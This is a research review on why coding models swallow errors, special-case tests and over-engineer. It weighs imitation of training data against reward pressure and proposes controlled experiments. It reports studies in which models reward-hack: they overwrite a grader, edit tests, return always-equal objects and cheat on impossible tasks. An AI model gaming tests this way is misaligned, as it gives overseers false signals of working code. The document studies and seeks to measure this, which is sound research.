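*Countdown-Code* planted examples of cheating. In a preliminary 2025 study at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether text that only discusses cheating can have a similar effect. They used synthetic-document fine-tuning, which OpenAI and Apollo Research later used to change o3's beliefs about its grader.

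Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents. In one, Claude always exploits its reward when it can. In the other, it never does and tries to do what users want. Neither set contains a demonstration of reward hacking. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. These are the rates of reward hacking for the two most capable models:

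| | No documents | "Claude cheats" | "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern did not hold for every model. The documents about cheating did not increase cheating in the second-largest model, and the documents about honesty did not reduce it in the smallest. Some criteria, such as whether an answer used overly complex language, were also vague.

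The coding test is closer to the defects in this report, but the models rarely tried to cheat in it. They saw the program that would grade their answers, and a flaw in it let them overwrite the test. After a light round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting, the model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never succeeded.

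More realistic post-training then removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the test and the increase in deceptive behaviour both fell to or near zero, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning in one version. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. The effects persisted more through RL than through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning trains the model on answers from outside, while RL trains it on its own answers.

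In a final experiment, the researchers took fine-tuned models that rarely reasoned about reward and trained them using RL with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and cheats. All the models cheated more after this, but those that had earlier trained on the documents about cheating also reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often than the rest. Fine-tuning had hidden this effect of the documents, and the later RL brought it out.

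That last result concerns how the models reasoned, not how often they cheated. The training setup was also unrealistic, because the researchers used 92 million to 150 million tokens of documents on one subject, all at the end of pretraining. The study therefore provides good evidence that a dormant effect is possible, but little evidence of how often ordinary training data causes one.

### Mid-training and the response to reinforcement learning

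The best measurements of interaction in larger models concern abilities, not defects. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave several base models one of two mid-training mixes. Both contained mathematics and code, and one also contained science. They then ran the same RL, on mathematics and code only, and tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

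| Model | Mid-training mix | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without science | 19.5 | 23.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With science | 21.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Without science | 19.0 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | With science | 29.1 | 52.9 | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Without science | 16.0 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | With science | 24.1 | 40.9 | 16.8 |

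For Llama, the scores for the two mixes differed by only 1.5 points before RL but by 11 points after it. Both scores before RL were below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The models were probably failing to give usable answers, so the test could not detect what the science data had taught them. For Granite and Mistral, most of the difference was already visible before RL.

Runwal and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the weights. In Granite, mid-training moved them about 580 times as far as RL did, yet RL raised the science score by up to 24 points. The two mid-training mixes moved the weights almost equally far but led to very different results. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and of little help in dividing the blame between stages.

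Models that score about the same before RL can respond to it differently. In *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.2 3B scored about the same after 70 billion tokens of mid-training on mathematics as after 100 billion, but the model with more mid-training did better after identical RL. The mid-training data also affected faults. During RL, the original Llama model began giving its final answer immediately and then repeating itself until it hit the length limit. Qwen2.5 3B did not develop this fault under the same RL. A Llama model mid-trained on a lower-quality collection of mathematics pages did, but better data helped to prevent it.

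Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a larger gap between two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3. Before RL, both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

One explanation might be that the second checkpoint simply produced better attempts for RL to reward. To rule this out in a further experiment, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after five billion tokens of mid-training. They saved attempts from each, assigned rewards at random, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same attempts and rewards. Over 16 runs, these were the average gains in accuracy:

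| Source of the attempts | Gain for the pretraining checkpoint | Gain for the mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint learned more from the attempts, whichever model wrote them. Runs varied widely, so comparing just one run of each could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The best run took the mid-training checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%.

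*Checking the Checkers* describes an earlier case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. One proposed explanation is that a technical feature of the training method strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If so, swallowed errors could become more common during RL even when the reward does not favour them, and a rise during RL would be weaker evidence for the pressure account than it appears.

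Mid-training does not always change what RL adds. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a coding agent, one with extra mid-training. After fine-tuning, the version with extra mid-training solved 63.2% of the repository tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 61.2%. After 20 steps of RL, they solved 63.0% and 60.4%. The effects of the two stages look roughly additive, but 20 steps of RL changed neither model much, so an interaction had little chance to appear.

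### When later training overrides earlier training

The effects of earlier training stages don't always last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose which ship to send on a trading trip. They mid-trained the models on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice.

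When the principles later conflicted, mid-training determined which one the models followed. Models mid-trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those mid-trained on text about profit chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the opposite principle, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

The effect also depended on the post-training method. With ambiguous examples, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after RL without step-by-step reasoning. In a version with such reasoning, the model often mentioned charter rules, sometimes word for word, but still chose the profitable ship.

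The result in *Countdown-Code*, where a small share of bad examples had a huge effect, is compatible with this one, though the two may seem to conflict. In both, a few examples decided between options that most of the later training did not distinguish. Honest and dishonest solutions earned the same reward in the Countdown game, and both principles fitted nearly all the shipping examples.

Many coding tests similarly fail to check error handling. If no test checks what happens when a file is missing, a program that reports the problem and one that hides it earn the same reward. Habits from earlier training would then have the most influence on which one the model writes. Even a few tasks that penalised hidden errors might override those habits, though none of these studies tested that for hidden errors.

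Some effects of pretraining survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data improved models' scores on alignment tests, and the improvement persisted through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The study did not include RL on tests.

### Why a test of the base model can miss the cause

The simplest reason is that the defect may be too rare to see. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that a limited number of samples cannot distinguish a behaviour a model never produces from one it produces very rarely. If a model cheats with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no cheating in *n* samples is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of showing no cheating in a test of 1,000 samples.

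RL samples far more attempts. Khalifa and colleagues trained on up to 4,000 problems for five rounds, with eight attempts at each problem per round. That makes up to 160,000 attempts, of which about 160 would be cheats if the rate stayed at one in 1,000. But the rate would rise, because RL makes the model more likely to repeat cheats that succeed.

Scoring paired continuations, such as `return 0.0` and `raise`, can reveal a defect that is too rare to show up in samples. But neither scoring nor sampling can detect a difference in how models will learn. Wang and colleagues' two checkpoints had similar scores before RL, and none of Hu and colleagues' models appeared to seek reward before the final experiment. A developer who compared the models in either study at that point would have concluded that the earlier data made no difference.

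Testing in the wrong setting can also hide a difference between models. Baines and colleagues had one model that still followed the charter and another that had mostly stopped. When asked about the charter in ordinary chat, the two recalled its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to claim to prefer rules to profit. Similarly, a model might correctly explain why programs should not hide errors, then write code that hides them.

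In the Countdown experiment, a test just before RL would have found almost no cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with or without the contaminated examples. A test just after RL would have found a 96% cheating rate in the contaminated model, making RL look like the only cause. Similarly, equal defect rates in Olmo 3 before and after mid-training would not rule out the model-rewritten Python as a cause. Researchers would have to put both checkpoints through the same later training and count the defects again.

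## What changes when models train on code that earlier models wrote?

Researchers can find out what one stage of a model's training contributed by putting two checkpoints through the same later training, but this does not identify the source of defects in the training data. Part of that data now comes from other models that have themselves been through post-training. A newer model can therefore pick up, through ordinary next-token prediction, a habit that an older model learned from a reward. A researcher comparing the newer model's checkpoints could easily conclude that it copied the habit from human programmers.

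### How model output returns to the training data

Public repositories are the route that developers control least. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, warn that code models could end up training on their predecessors' work this way. For a swallowed error, it might happen like this:

1. Reinforcement learning with partial credit rewards an older model for catching a failed exchange-rate lookup and setting the rate to 0.
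2. A programmer asks that model for a sales report. The program runs and most of the numbers look right, so the programmer publishes it on GitHub.
3. The developer of a newer model collects the repository. The file survives the usual filters because it is tidy, valid code.
4. Pretraining makes the newer model more likely to write the same kind of handler.

A careful reviewer could stop this at step 2, but often nobody reviews the code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which tracks coding agents' public activity, sampled 268 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from agents. All were in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a "like". For 56% of the pull requests, no human other than the author had reviewed the changes.

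Developers also add model-written code to training data on purpose. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes SwallowCode, a collection of programs that Llama 3.3 70B produced by rewriting human code. Like the rewritten Python in Olmo 3's mid-training data, these programs can carry the rewriting model's habits.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the most direct way for defects to pass between models. If the outputs are used as fine-tuning examples, a researcher can at least see the defect appear between the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. But developers also use model-written answers in mid-training, and then the base model already has the defect before fine-tuning starts.

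Keeping only the answers that run or pass tests, as Ai2 did for many of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, can make swallowed errors more common in the training data. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers swallow errors and all 20 run, while 20 of the other 80 crash. Removing the answers that crash leaves 80, so the share that swallow errors rises from 20% to 25%.

In all three cases, the newer model's training data *P* depends on the older model's post-training *Q*. Repairing the data would lower the newer model's defect rate, so imitation is a cause. Penalising hidden failures when training the older model would also have lowered it, so pressure on the older model is a cause too. Changing the newer model's own reward might not help much, even though the older model's reward started the problem.

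### How much of a defect could come from models

Suppose models wrote 20% of the files in a code corpus, and 20% of those files swallow errors, compared with 5% of the files people wrote. In a corpus of 1,000 files, 40 of the 200 model-written files and 40 of the 800 human-written files would have the defect. The defect rate for the whole corpus would be 8%, and models would have written half of the defective files.

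More generally, let *m* be the share of the corpus that models wrote, and let *r* be their defect rate divided by the human rate. The share of defective files that models wrote is then *mr* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*). With the same defect rates, so that *r* is 4:

| Model-written share of the corpus | Defect rate of the corpus | Share of defective files that models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75% | 17% |
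| 20% | 8% | 50% |
| 40% | 11% | 73% |

A smaller *r* makes the problem much milder. Parris found about 1.4 times as many exception-handling failures in agents' files as in human ones. At that ratio, models that wrote 20% of a corpus would account for only about a quarter of its failures.

If a newer base model reproduces the 8% rate, a researcher might attribute all eight points to human code, even though the rate would be three points lower if the older models had written code the way people do.

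The defect could then grow from one generation to the next. How fast it grows depends on whether post-training adds a fixed amount to the defect rate or multiplies it, which is the question of interaction again. Suppose every new corpus is 80% human code and 20% code from the previous model, and that each base model reproduces its corpus's defect rate. The first model trains on human code alone, and post-training raises its rate from 5% to 20%:

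| Model | Post-training adds 15 points | Post-training multiplies the rate by four |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 23% | 32% |
| Third | 23.6% | 41.6% |
| Eventually | 23.75% | 80% |

If post-training adds a fixed amount to the defect rate, the loop soon levels off and has little effect. If it multiplies the existing rate, the same 20% share of model-written code eventually makes the defect four times as common as in the first model. Real loops should be weaker than this, because programmers fix some defects before they publish and developers change their training methods between generations. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for swallowed errors.

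### How much public code comes from models

Many coding agents leave a marker on their work, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit. Researchers have counted these markers in several ways and got very different answers:

| Sample | Period | Share with signs of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,990 newest public pull requests on GitHub | Late November 2026 | 17.8% of pull requests |
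| Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% of pull requests |
| 128,018 established GitHub projects | January 2025 to February 2026 | 22.2% to 28.7% of projects |
| 5,682 repositories behind the most-used software packages | First half of 2026 | 4.1% of commits |
| 15 widely used projects, with a bias towards the language C | First half of 2026 | Under 1% of commits |

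The two pull-request figures come from Amplifying's Coding Agents Index, which also attributes a total of 225.8 million commits and pull requests to agents. The study of the 128,018 projects is *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The lowest figure is from RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, which covered about 24,000 commits.

The rows measure different things, which explains some of the gap. Robbes and colleagues count a project as an adopter if it has a single marked commit or a file of instructions for an agent. Among projects with marked commits and enough activity to measure, the median project had agent help in only 6.7% of its commits since adoption. The upper estimate of 28.7% also includes a guess at how many projects use agents without leaving a trace.

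The choice of projects matters even more. Applying the same detection rules to both commit samples gives 1.05% for RedMonk's 15 projects and 4.13% for the 5,682 package repositories. Counting only the two kinds of marker RedMonk used still gives 3.57% for the package repositories. Agent use is also very uneven, so a few busy projects can determine the result. The sample of the newest pull requests on GitHub includes many from small personal projects, which the other samples mostly leave out.

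The dates of these counts also matter, because the numbers are rising quickly. In the package repositories, the marked share of commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Amplifying counted 18,800 pull requests a week marked by Claude Code in December 2025 and 1.9 million a week by late November 2026, along with 3.8 million commits.

Finally, some agent-written code carries no marker. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn that off, and Codex does not sign commits at all. Robbes and colleagues found even one marked commit in only 61% of the projects that had agent files or instructions to ignore such files. Detection rules can also stop working. The November edition of Amplifying's index listed 23,134 pull requests a week from Google's agent Jules and 12,025 from GitHub's Copilot agent. A month later, the figures were 9 and 170. Such sudden drops could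 come from a change in the markers rather than in how much people use the agents. A similar change made Codex seem to vanish from the index in 2025.

Markers also miss most code that programmers accept from autocomplete or paste from a chat window. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) includes this code by using a classifier trained to recognise model-written Python functions. Given one human-written function and one model-written function, the classifier rated the second as more likely to be model-written about 96% of the time. The paper estimates that models wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US programmers contributed to GitHub projects by December 2024, when few projects used agents. Estimates for five other countries ranged from 11.7% in China to 24.3% in Germany.

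*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a less accurate classifier, which labelled 25% to 45% of files in GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories as model-written, depending on the language. The classifier was right 72% of the time on a test set that was half human code. Its published scores imply that it mislabelled about 29% of the human files, so it would label about 29% of a repository as model-written even if models had written none of it. Correcting for its known errors reduces the 45% for TypeScript to about 39% and the 25% for Java to an impossible −7%. For some groups of languages, the estimates also peaked in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

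### From commits to training tokens

None of these figures measures the share of training tokens that models wrote, partly because agents' commits are bigger. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit with agent help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a human commit. If agents made 5% of commits and each added three times as many lines as a human commit, they would write about 14% of the new lines.

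A training corpus usually contains current copies of files, including code that people wrote years earlier. Suppose a project had 100,000 lines before agents came into use and has gained 10,000 since. If agents wrote 14% of the new lines, they wrote only about 1.3% of the project. But they may have written nearly all of a project that started last month.

Developers then filter what they collect. Orel and colleagues used limits that they say match those in research on training code models, such as 6 to 300 lines of code per file and no extremely long lines. They also dropped files that failed to parse. Models write tidy files of moderate length, so these filters may remove more human code than model-written code. A filter for popular projects would probably remove more model-written code, because new projects have had little time to become popular.

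Deduplication, which removes near-copies, could also raise or lower the share of model-written code. People copy whole libraries from project to project, and removing those copies shrinks the human share. Models also produce repetitive code, and Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. Deduplication might leave only one copy of a handler that a model often writes, or it might keep hundreds because the surrounding code differs.

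A developer can measure these effects for code marked as model-written, but has to estimate them for unmarked code. Code rewritten by a model and answers distilled from one are easier to count, because the developer added them deliberately. They can also far outweigh the model-written code that comes in through GitHub.

### Ten generations of retraining

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, tested what happens when a code model trains on its own output again and again:

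1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on 50,000 samples of Python code.
2. They gave it training sequences of 128 tokens and had it continue each one for up to 2,048 tokens.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on this output, using the same number of samples, and repeated the process for ten generations.

The original fine-tuned model scored the code from every generation by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. If the model gives each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Average perplexity rose over the generations, and so did the variation between samples.

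This shows that the code drifted away from what the original model would have predicted, but not that it became more defective, because the researchers didn't run tests on it or count defects. Increasingly strange variable names, for example, would also raise perplexity. The initial code may not have been written by humans either. The dataset's name, "self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k", suggests that a model wrote the samples and that someone kept those that ran.

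Song and colleagues ran a shorter version of the experiment that did test whether the code worked. Four models trained on their own code for five rounds, and all four got worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 37.2% to 4.3% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with thorough tests. Code Llama-7B fell from 28.7% to 13.4%.

Filtering the code before each round helped only somewhat. When the researchers kept only code that compiled, Qwen finished at 9.8%. In the last round, 89.8% of its training samples could run, compared with 33.4% without the filter, but the model still lost most of its ability to solve problems. When the model chose its own best samples, it finished at 12.2%. In the clearest failure of self-review, the scores a model gave its own code rose while its test results fell. Checking that code compiles would not catch swallowed errors, because code that suppresses errors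 still compiles.

In both experiments, all the new code came from the previous model, so *m* was 100%. Real corpora mix sources and keep decades of human work. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes earlier research in which keeping the original human data and adding each generation's output made the decline much smaller. The two experiments are therefore poor predictors of what will happen to commercial models.

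The two experiments are also a poor test of whether a particular habit spreads. Neither included reinforcement learning between generations, so nothing rewarded models for swallowing errors. A mixed corpus can prevent a general decline and still pass on a specific defect. In the example above, 80% of the corpus is human code, yet the new base model swallows errors 60% more often than one trained only on human code.

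### Could researchers recover clean human code?

The simplest approach is to use only old code. Daniotti and colleagues used functions from 2018 as their main examples of human-written code, and Wang and colleagues used code from 2008–2010. A corpus that stopped at the end of 2020 would contain almost nothing from modern language models. If a model trained from scratch on that corpus, with no post-training, still swallowed errors, it could not have learned to do so from an older model.

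Some existing models come close to having been trained only on human-written code. SantaCoder, one of the models that Song and colleagues used, was trained on The Stack, a code collection released in 2022, before today's coding agents. Counting swallowed errors in its output would be an easy first check.

Old code is much less useful for estimating how much of a defect came from other models. A model trained on code from 2020 and one trained on code from 2026 would differ in many ways besides the share of model-written code, because libraries, languages and programmers' habits also change. Daniotti and colleagues added human examples from 2022 and 2024 for this reason. Some programmers may now also write more like the models they use, which would make recent human code a poor substitute for old human code.

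Dates can also be wrong. Programmers can set the date on a commit to anything they like, so the date an archive first saved a file is more reliable. If a developer has a model rewrite a file from 2015, the file contains model-written code despite its age. A dated corpus would therefore have to exclude rewritten files as well as recent ones.

Provenance records, which identify who or what wrote each piece of code, would allow comparisons within the same year. They work best for code that a developer generates deliberately, because the developer knows which model wrote it. They mostly don't exist for public code. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that none of the released datasets it examined recorded authorship for individual samples.

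Researchers could use agents' markers instead, but unmarked code may still come from a model. In the corpus of 1,000 files, suppose markers identify half of the 200 model-written files. The 900 unmarked files would then include 100 from models, and their defect rate would be 6.7%, compared with 5% for the human-written files alone. Marked files can also contain human-written code. When a programmer squashes several commits into one, a single marker can cover both human and agent work.

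Detectors need no records, but they do badly on unfamiliar code. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) trained one of the better ones in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.996 out of 1 on code like its training examples, but 0.789 on a test that included new languages and new kinds of software. In a similar test by Orel and colleagues, every detector they trained did worse than random guessing.

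The detectors also did poorly on the cases that matter most here. The best one labelled 58% of mixed human and model code, such as human programs that a model had rewritten, as entirely model-written. In a separate test, where it had to identify which company's model had written each sample, it labelled 48% of the code from the StarCoder family as human-written. Orel and colleagues suggest this is because the family includes base models trained mostly on human code. If so, a detector may partly rely on the style that post-training adds, and would miss model-written code that lacks it.

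Orel and colleagues found that explicit error handling made a detector less likely to label code as mixed. A researcher who used such a detector to sort a corpus would be sorting partly by error handling, so any difference in swallowed errors between the "human" and "model" piles could come from the detector itself.

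## Which experiments on open models could separate the explanations?

Researchers can train models themselves, changing one part of the training at a time, and count the defects in the code each model writes. Fully open models make this possible because anyone can restart their training from a saved checkpoint. Comparing existing code or finished models wouldn't isolate a cause, because researchers can't reliably tell which existing code a model wrote, and finished models differ in too many ways.

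### The design

The experiment changes three things: the code the model learns to predict, the example answers it imitates, and the reward.

1. Take a checkpoint from early in the pretraining of a fully open model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A checkpoint from after mid-training would be a poor choice, because that stage includes Python rewritten by another model.
2. Continue next-token training on 100 billion tokens, in three versions with the same ordinary text and the same amount of code. The unfiltered version uses a recent sample of public repositories. The defect-filtered version uses the same sample with the swallowed errors and over-engineered parts replaced. The dated version uses code that an archive saved before the end of 2020, when hardly anyone had a code assistant.
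3. Fine-tune a copy of each model on each of two sets of answers to the same 20,000 prompts. The clean set has none of the three defects, as far as checks can tell. In the contaminated set, 5% of the answers have one of them but still pass the tests shown in the prompt.
4. Give each of the six resulting models four treatments: no reinforcement learning (RL), RL on visible tests, RL on visible plus hidden tests, and RL on visible tests plus a quality score from a model judge.
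5. Have all 24 models write code for the same tasks, with the same prompts and decoding method.

Visible tests appear in the prompt, so a model can special-case them. Hidden tests use other inputs, and some make a file or service fail and require the program to raise an error. The test reward is the fraction of tests passed, because hiding a failure raises the reward most under partial credit.

Everything else stays fixed, including the number of tokens, the training steps, the RL problems and the number of attempts at each problem. Fine-tuning also teaches all 24 models the same chat format, which avoids the prompting problems of testing a base model.

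Compute is equal within each stage, but the models without RL get less training overall. Since even random rewards can change a model, a gap between the "no RL" and "visible tests" models could come from RL in general. Comparing visible tests with visible plus hidden tests is a cleaner test of the pressure account, because both models get the same amount of RL and only the reward differs.

By the early checkpoint, the model has already learned from some defective code. After 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, it would have seen about 35 billion tokens of code. If half of the next 100 billion tokens were code, about 40% of the code the "defect-filtered" model had seen would be unfiltered. The experiment would therefore tend to underestimate the effect of imitation, and a small effect of filtering would not rule out imitation as a cause.

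### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | Comparison | Swallowed errors | Special-cased tests | Over-engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of repository code | Unfiltered and defect-filtered code, with clean examples and no RL | Fewer after filtering | Little change, as repositories probably contain few | Less after filtering |
| Habits that older models left in public code | Unfiltered and dated code, with clean examples and no RL | Fewer with dated code | Little change | Less with dated code |
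| Imitation of example answers | Contaminated and clean examples, with no RL | More with contaminated examples | More, but perhaps too rare to see before RL | More with contaminated examples |
| Pressure from tests | Visible tests and visible plus hidden tests, with filtered code and clean examples | More with visible tests alone, mainly on hard tasks | More with visible tests alone | No difference |
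| Pressure from a judge | Visible tests with and without the quality score | More with the score, if the judge dislikes crashes | Little change | More with the score, if the judge takes length for care |
| Interaction | The effect of RL after contaminated and after clean examples | Larger after contaminated examples | Larger after contaminated examples | Larger after contaminated examples, mainly with the quality score |

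Measuring all three defects together helps separate the explanations, because their predictions differ most for special-cased tests and over-engineering. If over-engineering rose as much with a reward from visible tests alone as with the judge's quality score, the judge could not be the main cause. If special-casing became common in a model trained on filtered code and clean examples with a visible-test reward, imitation would be a poor explanation for it.

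The dated code gives the weakest comparison, since libraries and programming habits have also changed since 2020. It is most informative if it shows no difference. If a model trained on dated code wrote code that swallowed just as many errors, habits inherited from older models would probably not be needed to explain this defect.

Researchers should also name these comparisons before they see any results. Twenty-four models can be paired in 276 ways, which makes 828 comparisons for three defects. At the usual 5% significance level, about 41 of them would look significant even if no treatment had any effect.

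### Measuring the defects

Running a program is a better test for swallowed errors than searching its code, because a handler that catches every exception may still retry or report the failure. Each program would run twice, once with everything working and once with a fault, such as a missing file that it needs. A good program gives the right answer the first time and raises an error the second. Some tasks should also include faults that the program should tolerate, such as an unavailable optional cache. Otherwise a model that never caught exceptions would get a perfect score.

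The wording of these tasks may affect whether a model invents a value, so half of them could say that raising an error is acceptable, and the other half could leave the choice to the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose online tools sometimes failed without an error message. Even when a warning marked the result as suspect, the agents tended to answer with a number. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Those agents were answering questions, not writing programs, but a model writing code may likewise invent a value because it assumes it has to return one.

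To study special-cased tests, researchers can use tasks that no honest program can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. In one task, the correct count is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The instructions take priority, so any program that passes has cheated. For tasks in real repositories, *ImpossibleBench* ran the altered tests on both the original solution and the unchanged code, and discarded any that either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered answer and 3.4% of those with two contradictory tests.

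The cheating rate includes methods other than special-casing. In the tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Other models also returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted how often a function had been called. To leave special-casing as the only way to pass, the experiment should use tasks with one altered answer, lock the test files, run each test in a fresh process and accept only ordinary values as output.

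The prompt can also hide differences between models. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible tasks under a loose prompt, but on only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. If all 24 models got only the strict prompt, they might all rarely cheat and so look the same. It would be better to test each model with both prompts.

Over-engineering is the hardest of the three to detect automatically. A program can compare a model's code with a human solution and list the extra classes, options and wrappers, but people have to decide which of them the task needed.

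People should also check the other detectors, without knowing which model wrote the code, and should read samples that the detector passed as well as ones it flagged. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the programs that swallow errors and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If two models swallow errors in 5% and 8% of their programs, the detector would flag 8.75% and 11%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.25, and detecting it takes about 2.6 times as many tasks. A detector that makes different mistakes on different models' code is worse, because it could show a gap where there is none.

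The code that computes the reward needs checking for the same reason. Fetanat (2026) audited his own test-running program in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* and found four bugs. For one benchmark, the program defined the function that checks each answer but never called it. For another, it stored the tests as text and never ran them. It also counted some partial passes as full ones, and accepted objects that compare as equal to anything. All four bugs could only turn failures into passes. Fetanat had already trained three coding models with this program as the reward, and had to drop all three models from the analysis. Running the program on known-wrong code before training would probably have exposed the bugs.

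### How many tasks and how many training runs

Suppose one model swallows errors in 5% of its programs and another in 8%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of tasks needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.08, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or roughly 1,060 tasks per model. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about twice as many tasks per model, because an interaction compares two differences.

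The tasks have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent tasks. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at each of 106 tasks give only about as much information as single attempts at 193 independent tasks.

Testing two models on even 1,060 independent tasks only shows that those two particular models differ. Training involves chance, such as the order of the data and the attempts the model makes during RL. A random seed fixes these choices, so a run with another seed gives a somewhat different model. Fetanat trained two coding models that differed only in their seed. Their gains were 0.48 and 1.43 percentage points when scored by a weak model judge, but both were 0.71 when scored by a stronger one.

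More tasks cannot remove this kind of noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the defect rate between runs, *R* the number of runs per treatment and *n* the number of tasks per run. Treating all the tasks as independent, the standard error of the difference between two treatments is:

√( 2σ²/*R* + [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*Rn*) )

Here it is for a made-up σ of 1.5 percentage points:

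| Runs per treatment | Tasks per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 10,600 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 212 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1,060 | 1.1 points |
| 6 | 1,060 | 1.0 points |

Testing a single run on ten times as many tasks barely helps. Splitting the original 1,060 tasks among five runs helps much more and requires no extra testing. Researchers also have to estimate σ from so few runs, so they need about six runs, each tested on 1,060 tasks, for 80% power to detect a 3-point difference.

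The repeats have to include the continued training. Six RL runs that start from the same continued-training run share its random variation, so they can't be used to measure how much the effect of the code varies from one such run to another. Repeating the whole design six times takes 18 rounds of continued training, 36 of fine-tuning and 108 of RL.

### Fine-tuning on cleaner code

No one seems to have run the whole design, but several experiments cover parts of it. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) came closest to the comparison between unfiltered and filtered code. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4.4 million Python functions, of which a checker had flagged 4.98% as low quality. They then removed those functions, along with ones that had syntax errors, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The share of low-quality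 functions in the models' output fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. The success rate on a set of short programming problems hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%.

This is good evidence of imitation. The second model had about 6% fewer training steps, which seems too small a difference to explain the result. But each model was trained only once, so the significance test on 551,641 functions compares just those two models. Another limitation is that most of the checker's rules concern security. The first model also often wrote `if` statements whose branches do the same thing, which were rare in its fine-tuning data, so copying that data can't explain all of its faults.

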